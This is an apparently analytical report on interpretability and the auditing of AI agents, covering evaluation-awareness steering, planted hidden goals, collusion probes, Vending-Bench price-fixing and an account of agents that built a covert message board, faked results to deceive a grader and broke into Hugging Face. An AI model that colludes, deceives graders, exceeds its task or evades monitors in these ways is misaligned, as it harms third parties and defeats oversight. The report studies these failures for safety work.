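Steering might cause misbehaviour simply by damaging the model. To check this, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that damage does not explain the results for the chosen SAE features. The evidence is weaker for the prompt-pair directions because the researchers did not adjust those to the same length, so a random feature may have disturbed the model less than a prompt pair did.

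A direction can also represent more than its label suggests. Suppressing the SAE feature labelled "rationalism and AI safety" might remove some of the model's thinking about how an AI should behave, and suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less wary of fraud as well as tests. Anthropic considers such mixing unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out.

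The way the steered model behaved gives some reason for doubt. When it deleted the files, it did not discuss the deletion in its reasoning, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have somewhat impaired its reasoning. In longer, multi-turn audits, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

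The 8% figure is the highest result among 14 directions, at strengths the researchers had tuned to produce visible effects. The honeypots are also far more tempting than most of a model's real tasks, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Even if this had been the only direction tested, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%.

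The experiment does show that the original 0% was too reassuring. This would have been hard to show with simpler methods. An examiner can tell a model in the prompt that a scenario is real, but an unprompted assurance may itself look like part of a test. By the standard of this report, the Sonnet 4.5 audit is a better case for using internals than the investigations of the 2026 attacks, although it only reduced confidence in a set of tests and did not stop the release.

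### Measuring test recognition without activations

Anthropic also used a method that needs only the scores, called logits, from which a model computes the probability of each next token. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever has changed between an old model and a new one:

amplified = new + α(new − old)

In a hypothetical example, a model can begin its response either by calling the scenario a test or by starting the task. In the old model, the first option's logit is 6 below the second's, so its probability is σ(−6), or about 0.25%. In the new model, it is 3 below, and the probability is still only about 5%. Amplifying the change between the models with α = 1 makes the gap −3 + (−3 + 6) = 0, which raises the probability to 50%. Examiners can then see a rare tendency in a handful of samples.

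When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model identified scenarios as tests more often and earlier. In one example, the amplified version showed signs of recognising the test when Sonnet 4.5 itself did not. The method also exaggerated unrelated changes, such as a new bluntness towards users who got their facts wrong. It can show that a model has become more likely to recognise tests, but not how the model would behave if it didn't recognise them.

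A still simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In an experiment that took a couple of days, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a honeypot's prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

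Fable 5.2 had seemed honest across the full set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it had misreported the numbers its own code used in some transcripts that at first looked wrongly marked as cheating. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. These tentative results, which required no access to the model's activations, suggest that good behaviour in obvious honeypots may not carry over to less obvious ones.

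The added line shows only how a model behaves when it is more certain of being tested. Developers mostly want to know how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test at all, and suppressing its recognition of the test is still the more direct way to find out.

### What newer system cards report

Anthropic now routinely measures evaluation awareness from a model's internals during its audits. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their system card describes audits in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript and a language model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings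 connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The trend is worrying, but cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how recognizing a test changes what the model does. When awareness "shaped" a choice to refuse, the model might have refused anyway, or it might otherwise have committed a crime.

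The scoring method can't easily settle this, because it relies on judgement to connect a reading to an action, without changing the activations to see whether the action changes too. The 2025 experiment did change them, so despite its faults, the older audit is more informative on this question. Repeating it on a newer model would probably be harder, since a model with many overlapping signs of a test may still recognise the test after researchers suppress one direction.

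### Practising on planted problems

Nobody knows how many problems Sonnet 4.5 has, so its audit can't show how many the methods miss. Researchers can measure this only by planting problems in a model and asking others to look for them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The hidden goal was, in effect, to get high scores from the reward model regardless of what the user wanted. To instill it, the researchers taught the model about supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had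 never rewarded.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data.

This is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but less clear evidence for interpretability, because the winning teams had the data as well as the weights, and the data included documents describing the quirks the model had learned to exploit. An auditor could find those documents with a text search. The data would probably not include a description of a goal that emerged by accident during training, so SAEs might be more useful for finding one, but the search would also be harder for everyone.

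*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secret political loyalty, and the models don't disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the agent, which might fail to use them or misread the results. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the results may not apply to problems that arise unintentionally.

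These results fit the view of Nanda, Smith and colleagues that SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, while simpler methods work better once there is a specific question. Examiners begin a pre-release audit without knowing what problems to look for. An SAE feature that activates in an unexpected place can suggest a hypothesis, which they can then test with prompts.

### Can an unreliable check still help?

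Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should stop presenting interpretability as the one reliable way to catch a deceptive model. Current methods make errors and leave parts of a model's computation unexplained, so finding no sign of deception in the parts researchers understand doesn't rule it out in the rest. A future model might also represent deception in a way that today's tools, developed on weaker models, would miss. Nanda, Smith and colleagues add that a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie could do very well on a benchmark but fail to detect strategic deception.

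Nanda did not conclude that interpretability is useless. Behavioural tests are also unreliable, especially against a model that can recognise them, and a second check that fails for different reasons can catch some of the problems they miss.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could be worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that behavioural testing catches 80% of such problems. If the tests come back clean, and ignoring false alarms, the chance of a problem falls to

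0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If a second, independent check that catches only half of all problems also finds nothing, the remaining risk halves to 1.1%, which is a real gain. But reducing the risk to 0.1% would require the checks together to catch about 99% of problems, and nobody can currently demonstrate that rate. Even an auditor who found the planted problem in all 56 AuditBench models could claim, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 95% on similar problems.

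The benefit also depends on the checks being independent, but in practice both depend on the same test scenarios. Activations exist only while a model is processing input. If examiners never put the model in the situation that brings out a problem, interpretability tools that read its activations have little more evidence of it than a person reading its replies. Suppose the test scenarios bring out only 60% of serious problems. The two checks together then catch 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of them, and a clean result leaves a risk of about 4.9% instead of 1.1%. Better scenarios would reduce that risk more than a better probe could.

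### Why the audits gave no warning

The 2026 attacks exposed this shared weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted scope.

The audits had found related problems. Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had reported in the Mythos 5 system card that interpretability evidence indicated the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive, and that it did not always say when it was aware of being tested. But these white-box methods did not indicate that the model would spend hours working towards an attack on a public software repository. A release decision depends on how far a model will go as well as on whether it tends to misbehave, and a reading taken during a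 mild transgression may reveal little about a severe one.

Anthropic raised its overall estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment only after the attacks. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

The company has since added the kind of exercise its tests lacked, a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In every case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real.

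Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It seems to have reduced misconduct in Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, but in a hacking exercise a model may be more willing to attack if it believes nothing is real. Examiners could test this by suppressing the directions that represent evaluation awareness in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 during the simulated attack and counting how often the models continue. If they continued less often, the 30% would partly reflect a correct belief that nobody could be harmed. If they continued as often as before, the belief would look more like an excuse, as it did when investigators gave Mythos 5 evidence that its target was real.

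## Market manipulation and harm caused by many agents together

Audits examine one model at a time, but agents can together cause harm that isn't represented in any single model's activations. If a trading agent lies to its manager, the model probably represents the truth as well as the lie, so a probe has something to detect. But when two shops use agents that copy each other's last price, customers may overpay for years even though neither agent has lied, broken a rule or considered the customers.

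### When a model recognises that it is breaking the rules

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench evaluation, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. The company's post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to a competitor and noted that the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

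Fable 5 started every cartel in the first five runs against other models. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 further runs, compared with 4 of 12 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. The runs show that Fable 5 fixes prices, but they are weaker evidence that it does so more than Opus 4.8.

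A later model behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing products among sellers. It also broke 11 truces across all its runs, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one.

A monitor could catch Fable 5 without reading its activations, because its written output included both the rule and a plan to get around it. A probe might help if a future model made the same plan without writing it out. But like the reward-hacking probes, it might also activate when a model recognised the offence without planning to commit it, as Fable 5 did when it first ruled out price-fixing.

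Insider trading is another breach that a model can recognise. In a 2023 test, a language model playing a stock trader received an inside tip, traded on it, and hid the reason from its manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included this kind of deception in a 2025 study of linear probes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) summarises such work as showing that probes raise few false alarms overall, but some on honest text that discusses deception. A bank's compliance department produces a lot of such text, so the false-alarm rate might be higher at a bank than in ordinary conversation.

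These probes are also meant to detect the lie, which comes after the trade. They might miss an agent that traded on a tip and openly admitted it. A bank could instead compare the documents an agent opened with the shares it bought, or prevent a trading agent from opening confidential documents.

### A pricing game with nothing to confess

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every round. Each earns 10 if both prices are high and 5 if both are low. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 14 in that round, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 5 from then on.

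Let δ be the value of earning 1 next round instead of now. Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

14 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 14 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when 10 ≥ 14 − 9δ, which means δ ≥ 4/9. If δ is 0.9, the high price is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 59. If δ is 0.3, the high price is worth 14.3 and undercutting is worth 16.1. For agents that change prices every day or every hour, δ will usually be well above 4/9, because money earned a day or an hour from now is worth almost as much as money earned now.

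Neither agent has to do this calculation. Each could charge whatever its rival charged last time. If both start with high prices, prices stay high, and a seller that cuts its price soon loses the advantage because its rival matches the cut. If both start at the competitive price, customers keep paying that price. The agents follow the same rule in both markets, so knowing the rule isn't enough to tell which market is harmful.

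Researchers might find the price-matching rule in the agents' activations. But shops also match each other's price cuts when they compete, so a detector for matching would flag ordinary competition. A detector for collusion might find nothing, since an agent can copy a price without representing an agreement, a victim or a breach of the law.

Whether the matching sellers are colluding depends on the definition of collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) defines a group as colluding if its members communicate and the communication leads them to take harmful actions. The paper counts observing another agent's past actions as communication and doesn't require intent. By this definition the sellers are colluding if someone outside the group has classed the high price as harmful. Competition law usually requires some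 kind of agreement, so the same conduct might be legal. An investigator couldn't settle the question under either definition by examining one agent alone.

### Pricing agents in experiments

Language models have set high prices without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, and the researchers found similar results in auctions. Small, apparently harmless differences in prompt wording strongly affected how high prices went.

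The researchers also found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. In the pricing game, a price war would mean earning 5 a round after a single gain of 14. A model that avoids price wars for this reason may represent its behavior as cautious, and a human manager who gave the same reason might sound sensible.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested a different kind of market, in which sellers choose how much of several products to supply, and found that the agents divided up the market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), older pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error could also keep prices high, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models can start from instructions in plain English, which makes them easier for ordinary businesses to use. *How language model agents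 reshape price competition* (2026) cites a published blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude.

Fish and colleagues discovered the role of price wars by analysing the models' behaviour. Interpretability researchers could test this further by finding a direction in the models' activations that represents concern about price wars, suppressing it, and checking whether prices fall. To be useful as a safeguard, this steering would have to work better than rewording the prompt.

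### Reading several agents at once

Rose and colleagues put a probe on each agent in a group and combined the scores. In their main task, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. In some runs, two of the agents receive instructions to push the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. The simplest group score is the highest score of any agent. Another takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest:

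*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − (*s*₃ + *s*₄)/2

With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, *S* is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. If all four agents colluded and each scored 2.5, *S* would be zero, although the highest score would still look suspicious. The best way to combine scores therefore depends on how many agents are colluding, which is usually unknown. None of the five methods the researchers tried was best on every task.

The probes separated colluding committees from honest ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. They did almost as well on blackjack games in which one player hid the card count in ordinary table talk. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of the 20 colluding games, even when given some examples.

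Results were worse on six less familiar kinds of task, including a pump-and-dump scheme, in which agents talk up a share price before selling. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups. If one group in a thousand were colluding, only about 4% of alerts would be real.

This kind of test also has a flaw. Only the colluders had received an instruction to collude, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman checked for this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3-14B.

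A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish the colluders from the refusers (AUC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe that used refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but when they removed the instruction from the text and rescored the same messages, its AUC fell to 0.61. They also trained a "decision probe" on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to collude.

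| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Collusion attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% at best |

The decision probe's results suggest that activations contain some information about an agent's choice to collude, but too little for a good alarm. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private. Training the probe on more examples did not help.

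A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the operator can't see them, such as when an attacker has inserted them into a web page. It might also detect a collusive goal that came from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents' weights and gave them no instruction. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies, achieving an AUC of 0.995. But at the threshold chosen earlier, it also flagged 21% of the honest runs, so an operator would have to set a new threshold before using it.

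The probes also had access to evidence that was missing from the public discussion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, and the best monitor of public positions that the researchers could build caught only 5% of attempts. However, much of the probes' advantage came from detecting an instruction that the operator could often have found by checking the prompts.

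Pricing agents usually have no such instruction, and the evidence for probes is weakest on collusion that arises without one. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in a setting where two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a bug prevents them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUC of 0.73. Only two of the 229 cases contained written reasoning about colluding, so a text monitor might have missed them too. Some of the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

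In the one comparison that resembles collusion without instructions, Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published transcripts from the original version of that setting. The probe, which reads activations, scored at chance (0.50), while a classifier that only counted words in the messages scored 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is the clearest real case of harm by a group of agents. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

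The agents shared access to Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for each other there in May, using a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI blocked some of the routes after an outage in early July and resumed testing on 7 July.

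The next day, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the names of folders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

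Much of the board's work went into deceiving this imaginary grader. One agent with a large budget coordinated the others and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. The agents had successfully faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, all in small tests.

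The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the grader. One agent found working login details on the public internet and posted them. It later discovered that a specially made dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. Other agents reproduced the trick, and one of them ran its own code on the servers. About 700 agents joined in, and they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

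The board made the attack much more likely to succeed, even if it didn't make any single agent more capable or more willing to do harm. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries and each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making each one. If 700 agents work in isolation, the chance that any of them makes all three is less than one in a million. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%, so the group has about a 13% chance of making all three. An audit of one agent would find the same 0.1% chance per discovery in both cases.

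The agents did recognise this harm, however. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One went on to reason, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

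METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the board. This was so much text that METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent maliciously gave harmful code a harmless description, and Sol's review did not make the malice clear.

The investigators also couldn't query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they couldn't change the record and rerun the model, as Anthropic had done. With access, they could have removed the messages from other agents and counted how many agents still attacked. Henry (2026), in *Sacrifice Rational*, points out that OpenAI still holds the model's weights. Since a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it processes,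 OpenAI could recompute many of them from the stored transcripts.

Such a study might help explain why the agents trusted each other so readily. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Researchers could test whether the model represented a message from the board the same way as an instruction from a user. If it did, developers would have a reason to train it to distinguish the two. They could also try that training without the finding and measure whether agents became less willing to follow strangers' orders.

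### Surveillance, permissions and isolation

Most of OpenAI's remedies don't depend on activations. The company is restricting network access, isolating risky tests and monitoring agents' written reasoning more closely. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that it is watching which tools agents use and what they do with them. In a passage quoted by Henry, OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own estimate of how its new system would have performed, but it is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about their plans.

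Better detection would not have been enough by itself, because staff already knew about an earlier message board on 27 June and let the test continue. A probe would only have given them another alert to judge. The new rules address this weakness by requiring a run to stop if responders can't show within half an hour that an alert is false, according to Henry's account of OpenAI's report.

Isolating the agents could have prevented the sharing, whatever they intended. If each agent had its own copy of the package service, it could not have left messages there for the others. But isolation is difficult to get right. Before the attack, OpenAI had removed the shared login from new tests and blocked known routes, and the agents still found they could communicate through folder names. Counting new folders might have caught this, since the agents posted more than a thousand messages in the first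 few hours.

Monitoring also has to cover agents as a group. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. The same problem affects probes as much as text monitors. Before combining scores across agents, an operator needs a record of which agents can communicate, and can often get one from ordinary network logs.

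In a market, no single operator runs all the agents. Competing sellers may use models from different companies, and a seller will not normally let a competitor or a regulator read its agent's activations. A seller that has access to its agent's activations also profits from the high price. A company that supplied the model to competing sellers could in principle compare their agents' activations, but it would be monitoring its customers' business decisions.

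A regulator can observe prices without needing permission to look inside a model. It could check whether prices stay high when costs fall, or whether competitors respond immediately to every price cut. Neither pattern proves collusion, because high prices may have innocent causes. Customers will also have overpaid by the time the pattern is clear. But price data can reveal the harm even when both agents are only copying each other. Regulators could also require sellers to test their agents in a simulated market before using them, which would give some warning.

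Surveillance can change the sellers' incentives too. In the pricing game, a patient seller gains 5 a round from high prices. If a regulator detects overpricing in one round out of five, a fine of more than 25 each time would outweigh the gain. The seller would then want to know why its agent keeps prices high, and it could use its access to the agent's activations to find out.

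## Whether neurons and circuits are the right level to study

A seller could get several explanations of why its pricing agent keeps prices high. An engineer might point to the components that copy the rival's last price into the agent's reply, while a manager might prefer to hear that the agent avoids price wars. Both could be true, but neither fully explains why customers overpay, because that also depends on the rival and on where prices started. The table describes the same behaviour at six levels.

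| Level | What researchers study | A possible account of the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A single unit inside a layer | A unit fires when the text contains a rival's price |
| Feature | A unit of meaning, often a direction | "Competitor's price" is active when the agent sets its own |
| Circuit | Connected components that do one computation | Early components find the rival's price and later ones copy it |
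| Distributed representation | A pattern across many neurons, found by comparing examples of a behaviour with counterexamples | The activation lies far along a "caution" direction |
| Persona or goal | A lasting tendency of the model | The agent tries to avoid price wars |
| Whole system | The model with its tools, instructions and environment | Two agents match each other from a high starting price |

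Experiments with pricing agents support the account about price wars, while the four accounts above it are hypothetical. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have mostly started with neurons, features and circuits, hoping to assemble them into explanations of behaviour. Critics doubt that this can work, or that safety requires it.

### The case for starting higher

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person neuron by neuron. The essay recommends representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop that starts from patterns across many neurons.

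The comparison with other sciences doesn't clearly favour studying models at a high level. Weather forecasts rely on the physics of air, and doctors trace sickle-cell disease to one changed building block in a protein. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, agree that models are complex systems and compare studying them to biology. Biologists work at many levels, so a system's complexity alone doesn't determine which level researchers should choose.

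Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation were adequate, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

This argument is persuasive against any short explanation of a whole model. But an investigator usually wants to explain one behaviour, and most of those terabytes may have nothing to do with it. The argument also counts against representation engineering, because a direction with 8,000 entries, at two bytes each, takes up 16 kilobytes and so leaves out nearly everything.

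The essay's historical examples have the same limitation. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. These are real failures, but patterns across many neurons can be just as fragile. The direction in the web-agent study also worked much less well after a change of format.

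Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that individual components give little insight. The removals do show that many behaviours don't depend on any single layer. But if other components take over the removed layer's function, anyone who wants to eliminate a harmful behaviour has to find those components as well.

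Their practical claim, that safety research can progress without a mechanistic understanding, has held up better. Companies already use probes, which developers can build without knowing any circuits. The evidence for control is weaker, since the command-line agents still took far too many harmful steps after representation engineering.

### Predicting an agent without running it

Computational irreducibility may also limit how well an agent's behavior can be predicted from its internals. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. The Earth's orbit is different, because astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without simulating every day in between. An agent in an open environment may be irreducible, because each action changes what it sees next. If so, the best way to predict its behavior is to run it in that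 exact environment.

Long sequences of actions are hard to predict because the chance of at least one error grows with each action. If a tool predicts each action with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly predicts 100 actions in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems was many times longer than 100 actions.

Nobody has proved that AI agents are irreducible in this sense. Even if they are, a monitor doesn't have to forecast the whole run, because it can read the agent's actual activations at step 100. The web-agent probe needed to predict only one step ahead. Some questions about an entire run also have simple answers. For instance, an agent on a properly sealed network can't publish a package on the internet, whatever it decides to do.

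The argument is much stronger against studying an agent's internals to decide whether it is safe to release. Anthropic's audits didn't anticipate how far Mythos 5 would go, whereas simulating the incident afterwards readily reproduced the behaviour. Yet examiners can't simulate every situation in advance, and an exact copy of the real environment would include real victims. Running an agent also doesn't reveal which part of the model caused its behaviour, so developers may still need to study its internals to decide what to change.

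### Are neurons legible after all?

A neuron is different from an entry in an activation. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. Each neuron reads the activation, computes one number, and uses that number to scale a fixed vector, which it adds to the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

Here *aᵢ* is how strongly neuron *i* fires, and *wᵢ* is the vector it writes. In the toy network, a neuron with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) that fires at strength 5 adds (3, 4), which is 5 units of "login credential". A neuron therefore works like a steering vector that the network applies to itself in certain contexts.

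Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread such cases. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

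Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative firings separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons whose jobs expand during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes sense of a combination that would otherwise look arbitrary. But people can often find a connection between two things after the fact, and Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job.

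Predicting when a neuron will fire is a stricter test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would be a harder test. The researchers also switched neurons off and simulated them from their descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

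*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, examines what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that does unrelated jobs at different times.

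If neurons are this easy to interpret, researchers may not need to train an SAE before studying a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that researchers can describe a computation with about as few neurons as SAE features. Neurons are also part of the model, so using them avoids the information loss that occurs when an SAE reconstructs the model's activations.

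The number of neurons is still a serious problem. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold.

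Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, a run of 10,000 tokens would involve 128 million firings. If researchers could not interpret only 3% of those, nearly 4 million would remain unexplained, and they would still have to work out how the others combine.

This helps explain why experts disagree so sharply about the same results. Newsroom America reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because labeling each part explains little of what the parts do together.

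### From parts to complex behaviour

Circuits are supposed to supply that account. In work from the research lab Transluce, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. The network has to get from the city to the state and then to the capital. The method is an advance, but the task has a known answer and an obvious intermediate step, so researchers know what to look for. Better descriptions of neurons and circuits haven't yet explained complex behaviour, such as an agent's decision to attack a public software repository.

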